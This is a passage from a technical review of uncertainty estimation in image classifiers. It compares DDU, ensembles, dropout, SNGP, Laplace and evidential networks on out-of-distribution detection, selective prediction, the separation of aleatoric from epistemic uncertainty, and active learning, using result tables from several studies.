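|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukhoti and colleagues, 2021 | 0.979 | 0.940 | not tested | 0.972 |
| Postels and colleagues, 2022 | 0.663 | 0.925 | 0.885 | 0.937 |
| Sarhangzadeh and colleagues, October 2026 | 0.852 | not tested | 0.842 | 0.919 |
| Hofman and colleagues, November 2026 | not listed separately | 0.884 | 0.898 | 0.948 |

Results span about 0.05 for the ensemble and about 0.06 for SNGP and dropout, but 0.32 for DDU. DDU can match an ensemble, but other groups have not reliably reproduced that result.

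The settings explain some of the difference. Postels and colleagues chose each method's settings by the loss on held-out familiar images. For DDU on CIFAR-10 this gave a spectral limit of 7, which is so loose that it seldom takes effect. For DUQ it gave a gradient penalty of zero, which removes DUQ's protection against feature collapse. Their networks were also less accurate, with the plain network reaching 88.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.0 per cent for Mukhoti and colleagues' network. Weaker networks may also have hurt their ensemble, which had an AUROC of 0.758 with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar dataset, while the other two studies that ran this test found 0.913 and 0.901.

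Sarhangzadeh and colleagues' other comparisons are more favorable to DDU. They used five-member ensembles and five dropout passes, and tested on MiniImageNet (a selection of ImageNet classes) and two collections of medical images.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | MC dropout | DDU | Ensemble | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.842 | 0.852 | 0.919 | 0.926 |
| MiniImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.816 | 0.842 | 0.841 | 0.804 |
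| Blood cells | Tissue slides | 0.938 | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.942 |
| Tissue slides | Blood cells | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.447 |

DDU beat dropout in three of the four tests and matched or beat the ensemble in two. The Laplace method did best on house numbers but worse than guessing on tissue slides, so DDU is not the only low-compute method with erratic results. All of these methods were baselines for a new method, and their own developers might have tuned them further.

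In segmentation, Sarhangzadeh and colleagues measured the correlation between uncertainty and error on aerial photographs of roads, retinal blood vessels, liver scans and brain tissue. DDU's correlation was 0.01 to 0.04 lower than the ensemble's on all four. These gaps are much smaller than the ones Postels and colleagues found, perhaps because the test images came from the same collections as the training images. When the test images came from other collections, DDU detected the change better than dropout in all three tests and better than the ensemble in one.

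### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

Hofman and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison. They trained ResNet-18s from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, averaging the results over three runs.

Their near-OOD test for CIFAR-10 uses pictures from CIFAR-100, and the far-OOD test averages the results for handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the near-OOD images come from SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from the classes most easily confused with the 1,000 training classes, and NINCO, which has 5,879 images that its makers inspected one by one to make sure that none showed a training class. The far-OOD images are textures and photographs of plants and animals.

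| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | not tested | not tested |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| MC dropout | 0.838 | 0.894 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.785 | 0.821 |

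On CIFAR-10, the 2021 result holds again, this time against an ensemble of ten models. DDU matches the ensemble on near-OOD images and slightly outperforms it on far-OOD ones. DUQ, SNGP and dropout all perform worse than the plain network.

On ImageNet, DDU's near-OOD score falls to 0.681, almost 0.1 below the plain network and the lowest in the table. On far-OOD images, DDU still scores above the plain network and dropout, but not the ensemble. SNGP scores below the plain network on both near-OOD and far-OOD images.

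The ensemble's advantage on ImageNet is small for near-OOD images (0.783 against 0.777) and larger for far-OOD images (0.820 against 0.779). This advantage may be understated because all ten members started from the same pretrained weights. Last-layer Laplace matched the ensemble with a single pass through the network.

Temperature scaling, an even simpler change, raised the plain network's scores to 0.788 on near-OOD images and 0.803 on far-OOD ones, overtaking DDU. It doesn't change the predicted class, but with 1,000 classes it changes how much the less likely classes contribute to the entropy, and so how the images rank.

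### Why DDU's ranking falls

Hofman and colleagues changed the images, the number of classes, the architecture and the pretraining between the two sets of experiments, so their results cannot isolate a cause. At least three explanations are plausible.

ImageNet has too few images per class to estimate DDU's covariance matrices well. Each fitted Gaussian has no spread in at least 768 of the 2,048 feature directions. A small correction makes the matrix invertible, but any deviation in those directions still lowers the density sharply. New photographs of familiar classes deviate in them too, so a subtle difference may be missed, although a large one, such as that between a texture and an animal, can still stand out. CIFAR-10 does not have this problem because its ResNet-18 has only 512 features and each class has about 4,500 training images.

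This explanation fits the gap between near and far OOD images, but it is incomplete. Mukhoti and colleagues had the same shortage of images when they fitted one matrix per class on ImageNet, but their DDU beat a three-model ensemble on ImageNet-O.

A second possible explanation is the fine-tuning. Mukhoti and colleagues' method, DDU, relies on spectral normalisation to shape the features during training, but Hofman and colleagues started from weights pretrained without it and fine-tuned them for only 20 epochs. Fine-tuning does not harm every single-pass method, since ImageNet pretraining improved DUE in Charpentier and colleagues' experiments. But DUE trains its output layer together with the features, so the features can adapt to it, whereas DDU fits its Gaussians after training.

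The third explanation is that near-OOD images resemble the known classes. A network trained on many breeds of dog will give an unfamiliar breed much the same features as the familiar ones, so the density may be high. Softmax entropy can still be high, because the network splits its probability among several breeds. Class probabilities are therefore a useful signal when an image resembles several known classes, which can happen more often with a thousand classes than with ten. The plain network's respectable score of 0.777 is consistent with this. A high score in this test need not mean that a method measures ignorance, since part of the signal is confusion between known classes.

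On MiniImageNet, which lies between the two extremes, DDU still matched the ensemble. But in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, DDU ranked last of 18 methods at detecting mildly corrupted ImageNet photographs, which also tests sensitivity to subtle differences.

### Declining to answer

For selective prediction, Hofman and colleagues report the area under the accuracy curve. One minus this area is the average error rate over all rejection rates, so 0.997 means an average error rate of 0.3 per cent.

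| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten | 0.997 | 0.935 |
| DDU, softmax entropy | 0.995 | 0.928 |
| Plain network | 0.993 | 0.927 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.993 | 0.916 |
| DUQ | 0.992 | not tested |
| SNGP | 0.991 | 0.892 |
| MC dropout | 0.990 | 0.921 |

The differences are larger than they look. On CIFAR-10, dropout's average error is about three times the ensemble's. On ImageNet, the average error is 6.5 per cent for the ensemble, 7.3 per cent for the plain network and 10.8 per cent for SNGP. The measure combines the network's accuracy with the quality of its ranking, so an ensemble benefits from its better accuracy as well as its uncertainty score.

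DDU's results here come from its softmax entropy and not its density, so its near tie with the plain network on ImageNet is expected of two ordinary classifiers. A single plain network is thus a strong competitor for this task, as Hofman and colleagues also note, but they ran this test on undamaged images. On the damaged images that Postels and colleagues used, softmax entropy was clearly worse than dropout and ensembles at predicting mistakes, so a plain network's good result may not hold when conditions change.

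### The same networks with a different score

Several of these comparisons depend on how one turns the predictions into a single uncertainty score. Hofman and colleagues rescored their ten CIFAR-10 networks with the credal wrapper, which needs no further training. For each class, it finds the lowest and highest probability that any network gives. The score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among all probability distributions that fit within these ranges.

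Suppose two members give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Between those probabilities, entropy is highest at 0.5 (0.693) and lowest at 0.9 (0.325), so the score is the difference, 0.368. The mutual information of the same two predictions is 0.102.

Scoring the ensemble with the credal wrapper instead of mutual information raised its AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.901 to 0.918 for near-OOD images and from 0.928 to 0.952 for far-OOD images. DDU's far-OOD AUROC of 0.935 falls between the ensemble's two results. On ImageNet, the same change raised the ensemble's AUROC from 0.783 to 0.800 for near-OOD images and from 0.820 to 0.828 for far-OOD images.

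Hofman and colleagues got lower results when they split the uncertainty based on the most likely class instead of the entropy. The epistemic part of this split is zero whenever all the predictions agree on that class, which they usually do, even on unfamiliar images. With house numbers as the unfamiliar collection, the ensemble fell from 0.948 to 0.877, and SNGP, whose samples rarely disagree about the class, fell from 0.884 to 0.568. For selective prediction, the choice of score made little difference.

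## Do dropout, ensembles or evidential networks separate the two kinds any better?

Dropout and ensembles give an aleatoric and an epistemic estimate for every input, but on real images the two mostly rise and fall together. The broadest evidence is from *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, which compared nineteen methods on CIFAR-10 and all of them except DUQ on ImageNet. Twelve of the methods, including dropout, deep ensembles, SNGP and the Laplace approximation, produce a distribution of predictions for each input, so the entropy decomposition applies.

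### Checking against human disagreement

Aleatoric uncertainty is easier to check than epistemic uncertainty, because one can ask many people to label the same image. For CIFAR-10H, 2,571 online workers gave 511,400 labels to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, about 51 per image. If 30 of 50 people say "cat" and 20 say "dog", the label proportions are (0.6, 0.4) and their entropy is 0.67 nats. ImageNet-ReaL also provides multiple labels for ImageNet photographs. The benchmark treated the entropy of these human labels as the true aleatoric uncertainty and used the detection of damaged images as a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty.

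Rank correlation measures how closely two scores agree on the order of the images, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.93 or above for eleven of the twelve. Selecting the images with the highest epistemic part would therefore give much the same images as selecting those with the highest aleatoric part.

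Some correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty is inevitable, because ImageNet has fewer training examples of the kinds of image that people disagree about, and a network's epistemic uncertainty about those images is therefore higher too. To estimate how much, the benchmark correlated human disagreement with each method's epistemic estimate and found at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. It attributes the rest of the correlation between the two estimates to the decomposition.

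The 0.45 is a rough figure. Human labels agree completely on many images, and these ties lower any correlation with human disagreement. But if ambiguity leaks into the epistemic estimates, it raises the correlation and makes too much of it look inevitable. For almost all methods, the best score had a rank correlation with human disagreement of only 0.37 to 0.46, so some epistemic estimates follow human disagreement about as closely as the scores researchers picked for that purpose.

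The two parts were not specialised for their intended tasks either. On ImageNet, the aleatoric part was almost always better than the epistemic part at detecting damaged photographs, although the damage should mainly raise epistemic uncertainty. Mixing damaged photographs into the test set barely lowered the correlation between the parts.

### Pairing two different scores

The benchmark got a much lower correlation, 0.15, by pairing scores from two different methods, the Mahalanobis distance and the softmax score of a plain classifier. The Mahalanobis distance was uncorrelated with human disagreement, which is desirable in an epistemic score, and it was the best method at detecting damaged photographs.

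That detection result has a large caveat, because the benchmark tuned the method on the same kinds of damage, at the same strength, as it used in the test. At the next level of damage, ensembles did better, and at the two strongest levels the method did worse than the plain classifier. The two estimates do have a low correlation, but one of them is a detector for damage of a particular strength.

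A low correlation is also easy to get, since even a random number is uncorrelated with the softmax score, so both scores must also work on their own tasks. DDU also pairs a density with softmax entropy and needs no damaged images for tuning, but its density was the worst detector in this test. Neither pair solves the problem. The benchmark still recommends pairing different scores, because both parts of the entropy decomposition come from the same set of class scores.

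### Objections to the formulas

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* argues that the formulas would mislead even if we could sample the plausible networks perfectly. Its examples use two classes, so each network predicts one number, the probability of the first class. The table converts two of the examples to nats.

| Predictions of the plausible networks | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
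|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Half of them 0, half of them 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The first row is the usual way to represent complete ignorance, so its epistemic uncertainty should be at its maximum, but under the formula 72 per cent of the uncertainty is aleatoric. In the second row the learner knows a good deal, since it knows the outcome is certain one way or the other, yet mutual information is at its maximum. This happens because mutual information measures conflict between predictions, which ignorance need not produce.

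Mutual information also depends on where the predictions lie. It is 0.027 for predictions spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.047 for predictions spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, although both sets narrow the probability down to an equally wide range.

Average entropy can misstate aleatoric uncertainty because it averages over the learner's beliefs, which may be wrong. If the learner knows nothing about a coin, the true aleatoric uncertainty could be anything from 0 (a two-headed coin) to 0.693 (a fair one). Average entropy gives 0.5, which is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true value.

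The last objection is to treating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. For a coin of unknown bias, good measures of total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If those maxima are equal, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves zero for the aleatoric part, even if the coin is fair. The difference can at best be a lower limit on the true aleatoric uncertainty. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that the same arithmetic explains why networks that all give even odds out of ignorance get a mutual information of zero.

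These objections weaken the proportions more than the ranking. AUROC depends only on whether unfamiliar inputs score above familiar ones, and the ignorant learner's 0.193 is still above the 0 for an input on which every network gives even odds. But a doctor who reads "28 per cent epistemic" as a fact about a scan would be misled.

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* also reports some of the same faults in trained networks, using deep ensembles and the Laplace approximation. Shrinking CIFAR-10 photographs to three by three pixels greatly reduced the ensemble's accuracy and raised the aleatoric part, but the epistemic part stayed very low. In another test, networks trained to tell tall rectangles from wide ones were given random polygons. The Laplace approximation raised almost only the epistemic part, as one would hope, while the ensemble raised both. On near-squares,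 which are ambiguous, the ensemble gave a sensible division, but the Laplace approximation wrongly put most of the uncertainty on the epistemic side. The division therefore depends on the method as well as on the formula.

Some researchers have tried to repair the measures by computing them separately for each class, as in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024). Variance, for example, can be split this way. Suppose two networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, and a yes-or-no outcome with probability 0.5 has a variance of 0.25. This is the sum of 0.09, the average variance within each network's prediction, and 0.16, the variance between the networks. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) also breaks epistemic uncertainty down by class, and tests its measure against mutual information by replacing 10 to 50 per cent of the training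 labels at random. A sound epistemic measure should hardly change, since the images are the same.

### Changing one kind of uncertainty at a time

De Jong and colleagues object to the correlation test. If the hard images in a dataset are both ambiguous and rare, even perfect estimates of the two uncertainties would correlate, so a high correlation doesn't prove that either estimate is bad. They propose deliberately changing one kind of uncertainty and measuring how both estimates respond. Training on 1 to 100 per cent of the data changes epistemic uncertainty, and replacing 0 to 100 per cent of the labels with random ones changes aleatoric uncertainty.

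An estimate has to pass two checks. It must follow its own kind of uncertainty (consistency) and ignore the other kind (orthogonality). Checking only the first is not enough, because a score that simply reports total uncertainty follows both. With u_a and u_e for the two estimates and U_a and U_e for the true uncertainties, their error score is

UDE = ¼ · (|ρ(u_a, U_a) − 1| + |ρ(u_e, U_e) − 1| + |ρ(u_a, U_e)| + |ρ(u_e, U_a)|)

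Here ρ is a correlation across the runs of an experiment, and each run's loss of accuracy is a proxy for the true uncertainty. Perfect separation gives a UDE of 0. A method that reported total uncertainty as both its aleatoric and its epistemic estimate would score 0 on the first two terms and 1 on the others, for a UDE of 0.5.

The table gives results for three methods and two ways of splitting the uncertainty, the entropy decomposition and Gaussian logits. With Gaussian logits, the network outputs a mean and a variance for each class score. The average variance is the aleatoric estimate, and the variation of the means between runs is the epistemic estimate. Flipout is a Bayesian method that samples the weights of some layers. The results are averaged over CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, a tabular dataset of wine measurements and a set of brain recordings.

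| Method | Entropy, CIFAR-10 | Entropy, average | Gaussian logits, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.295 | 0.460 | 0.729 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.415 | 0.434 | 0.590 |
| Flipout | 0.312 | 0.363 | 0.507 |

The entropy decomposition separates the two kinds of uncertainty better than Gaussian logits do, but the average error for dropout and ensembles is still not far below 0.5, the error of a method that doesn't separate them at all. Nearly all of the error comes from the orthogonality terms.

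The most encouraging result is for an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet. Its mutual information followed the amount of training data almost perfectly (an error of 0.026, where 0 is ideal) and ignored label noise (0.015). Its average entropy followed label noise but also changed with the amount of data (0.947). Under these conditions, the ensemble gives a usable epistemic score, and only its aleatoric score fails. Two alternatives to mutual information, one based on divergences between pairs of networks, reacted strongly to label noise.

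Pretraining made the separation worse. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from the same ImageNet weights and got a UDE of 0.545, compared with 0.332 for networks trained from scratch. The epistemic estimates were tiny, probably because networks that start from the same weights stay similar. This could explain part of the high correlation on ImageNet in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, which used pretrained networks there. But its correlations were even higher on CIFAR-10, where it trained the networks from scratch.

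The two groups may both be right, because they measured different things. De Jong and colleagues look at averages over a whole test set and acknowledge that a good average guarantees nothing for single images. An ensemble's mutual information could rise on average when training data are scarce and still rank individual images in nearly the same order as the average entropy does.

The studies do contradict each other on whether the aleatoric estimate rises or falls as the training set grows. It rose in de Jong and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10. When *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* repeated part of this work, the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.235 with a tenth of the data to 0.084 with all of it, and *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* reported a fall in three of four cases. Training length is a likely reason for the difference. De Jong and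 colleagues gave small training sets proportionally more epochs, so networks given 1 per cent of the images were trained on each one a hundred times as often, and such networks tend to become overconfident. Both the rise and the fall are errors, because the noise in the data did not change.

### Does the split exist at all?

The two kinds may be hard to separate partly because epistemic uncertainty has no true value to estimate, as Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*. Aleatoric uncertainty belongs to the process that generates the data, but epistemic uncertainty depends on the learner, its assumptions and its prior knowledge. Letting a model fit the data more flexibly raises its epistemic uncertainty about the same image. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) similarly view the split as a modelling convention.

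De Jong and colleagues concede much of this in the February 2026 version of their paper. They note that experts define the two terms differently, and that strict regularisation can make uncertainty appear aleatoric when it would appear epistemic in a less constrained network. The person using the estimate may also have information that the model lacks, so an image that is ambiguous to the network may be easy for a nurse who has met the patient. They argue that one can still test an estimate by changing the data and checking how the estimate responds, provided that everyone states their definitions first.

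*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* goes further and suggests replacing a general uncertainty estimate with a separate score for each task. This seems right for most users. The epistemic share of an image's uncertainty is defined only for a particular choice of features and architecture, but an experiment can show whether a hundred more labels for similar images would improve accuracy.

### Evidential networks

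Evidential networks are meant to report both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass, without an ensemble or repeated dropout runs. Murat Sensoy and colleagues introduced the best-known version, evidential deep learning (EDL), in 2018. The network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. It has one positive parameter β_c for each class c. With K classes,

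β_c = e_c + 1, S = Σ_c β_c, p_c = β_c / S, vacuity = K / S

The evidence e_c is never negative and works like a count of training examples that support class c. The total S is the concentration, and a higher S means a narrower distribution. The vacuity is 1 when there is no evidence and falls towards 0 as evidence grows. If the evidence is the exponential of the class score, the vacuity equals the Dempster–Shafer metric that SNGP uses.

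| Input | Evidence for cat, dog | Class probabilities | Vacuity | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat photograph | 8, 0 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Ambiguous photograph | 9, 9 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Bird photograph | 0, 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The ambiguous photograph and the bird have the same class probabilities but differ in vacuity. The entropy decomposition, which has an exact formula for a Dirichlet distribution, also gives the bird the highest epistemic uncertainty of the three. But it still assigns 0.50 of the bird's 0.69 nats to aleatoric uncertainty, as in the example of complete ignorance.

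All this depends on the network giving the bird little evidence, and nothing in the formulas makes it do so. PostNet, which dates from 2020, tries to ensure it by computing the evidence from a density:

e_c = n_c · p(z | c)

Here n_c is the number of training images in class c, and p(z | c) is the density of the features z under a normalising flow fitted to that class. With 5,000 cat photographs, a density of 0.002 gives 10 units of evidence. A density must integrate to 1 over the feature space, so PostNet cannot assign high evidence everywhere, though it can still suffer from feature collapse.

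### Why the loss does not teach uncertainty

A network can learn class probabilities from labels because a proper scoring rule is lowest, on average, at the true probabilities. Bengs and colleagues show that this reasoning does not extend to learning a distribution over those probabilities. The network would need examples of probabilities drawn from that distribution, but the training data contain only labels. No such examples can exist, because each input has a single true set of class probabilities.

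EDL's main loss is the squared error of the class probabilities, averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. For a coin with outcome y (1 for heads, 0 for tails) and a distribution over the probability θ of heads, this average is

E[(y − θ)²] = (y − mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance only adds to the loss, so the best distribution has zero variance. The loss is lowest for a spike at exactly 0.7 both after 7 heads in 10 tosses and after 7,000 heads in 10,000, so minimizing it gives complete certainty whatever the amount of data. Bengs and colleagues prove this for convex losses in general. The result is worse for concave losses, because the best distribution is a spike at 0 or 1, and the observed tosses have already ruled out both values.

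The natural reply is that real evidential networks add a regulariser, a term that rewards spread. EDL penalises evidence for the wrong classes, and PostNet adds λ times the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution. Bengs and colleagues agree that such a term can work in principle, since Bayes' rule itself amounts to minimising a loss plus a divergence from the prior. The difficulty is the weight λ. If a network with PostNet's loss could output any Dirichlet distribution it liked for the coin, the best one would have the parameters

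β_c = 1 + f_c / λ

where f_c is the observed share of outcome c. The number of tosses does not appear in the formula. The next table uses λ = 0.01 and compares the result with Bayes' rule from an even prior.

| Data | Regularised loss: β, vacuity | Bayes' rule: β, vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| 7 heads in 10 tosses | (71, 31), 0.02 | (8, 4), 0.17 |
| 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses | (71, 31), 0.02 | (7,001, 3,001), 0.0002 |

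Under the regularised loss, the choice of λ determines the epistemic uncertainty at the optimum. A trained PostNet need not reach this optimum, because its densities and class counts restrict what the network can output, but the loss still pushes it towards it.

In 2023, the same three authors extended their analysis to scoring rules for distributions over probabilities. Maohao Shen and colleagues asked in the title of a 2024 paper whether the uncertainty of evidential networks is "a mirage".

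The best evidence in favour of evidential networks comes from *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, where EDL and PostNet were clearly the best methods on ImageNet at ranking wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones. However, their classification accuracy was lower, and the advantage disappeared when the benchmark compared networks of similar accuracy. EDL also did not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, since its aleatoric and epistemic estimates on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of 0.9993.

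In 2026, Hofman and colleagues found both methods weak. The table shows the AUROC for near-OOD and far-OOD images and the area under the accuracy curve for selective prediction.

| Data | Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Selective prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 | EDL | 0.861 | 0.890 | 0.987 |
| CIFAR-10 | PostNet | 0.837 | 0.887 | 0.989 |
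| ImageNet | Plain network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.927 |
| ImageNet | EDL | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.907 |
| ImageNet | PostNet | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.879 |

On ImageNet, PostNet's epistemic score is barely better than guessing. The large number of classes probably makes the task harder. Every class starts with a parameter of 1, so to give one class a probability of 0.9, EDL needs 8 units of evidence with two classes, 80 with ten and 8,990 with a thousand. EDL's regulariser also grows with the number of classes. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* had to cut the regulariser's weight from 1 to 0.001 on ImageNet before the network would learn at all.

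### Does separating them help?

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is useful because they call for different responses. De Jong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is unsure about two photographs, one showing an unfamiliar object in plain view and the other an object that is hidden. A human expert can help with the first, but the second needs a new photograph, and a system can route them correctly only if it scores the two kinds separately.

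Active learning provides a numerical test of the same idea, since selecting images by an epistemic score should avoid wasting labels on ambiguous ones. Hofman and colleagues ran each method twice, once with its epistemic score and once with its total uncertainty (softmax entropy in the case of DDU). They also tested margin sampling, which needs only an ordinary classifier and picks the inputs whose two most likely classes have the closest probabilities. The datasets were the table of capital letters, a synthetic table with five classes (OpenML 156) and CIFAR-10. Results are reported as test accuracy averaged over each run.

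| Choice of examples | Letters, epistemic | Letters, total | OpenML 156, epistemic | OpenML 156, total | CIFAR-10, epistemic | CIFAR-10, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.783 | 0.857 | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| MC dropout | 0.962 | 0.963 | 0.655 | 0.822 | 0.817 | 0.817 |
| DDU | 0.943 | 0.956 | 0.693 | 0.839 | 0.814 | 0.819 |
| Variational last layer | 0.934 | 0.947 | 0.818 | 0.779 | 0.824 | 0.822 |

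| Baseline, plain network | Letters | OpenML 156 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin sampling | 0.959 | 0.890 | 0.815 |
| Random choice | 0.934 | 0.875 | 0.794 |

Total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty almost everywhere, and much better on OpenML 156. The exception on OpenML 156 was the variational last layer, where even total uncertainty didn't beat random choice, although margin sampling did. Much of the ensemble's lead on CIFAR-10 comes from better classification, since an ensemble that chose its images at random already matched margin sampling.

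Epistemic scores did better on Dirty-MNIST, whose pool has sixty ambiguous digits for every clear one, and this ratio explains much of the difference. In ordinary data, inputs with high aleatoric uncertainty tend to lie near the boundary between classes, and Hofman and colleagues suggest that labelling them helps the network learn where the boundary is. CIFAR-10 has few ambiguous images, which fits the two scores performing almost equally there.

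Ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation, because in Mukhoti and colleagues' test on ordinary MNIST the ensemble also needed fewer labels when selecting by mutual information than by predictive entropy. Hofman and colleagues note that a selection rule can only be as good as the estimate behind it, and a network trained on a few hundred examples may estimate epistemic uncertainty badly. Before choosing a score, a team could have two people label the same small random sample. If they often disagree, the pool resembles Dirty-MNIST and an epistemic score may be worth using. If they seldom disagree, margin sampling on one ordinary network is a strong choice that needs much less computation.
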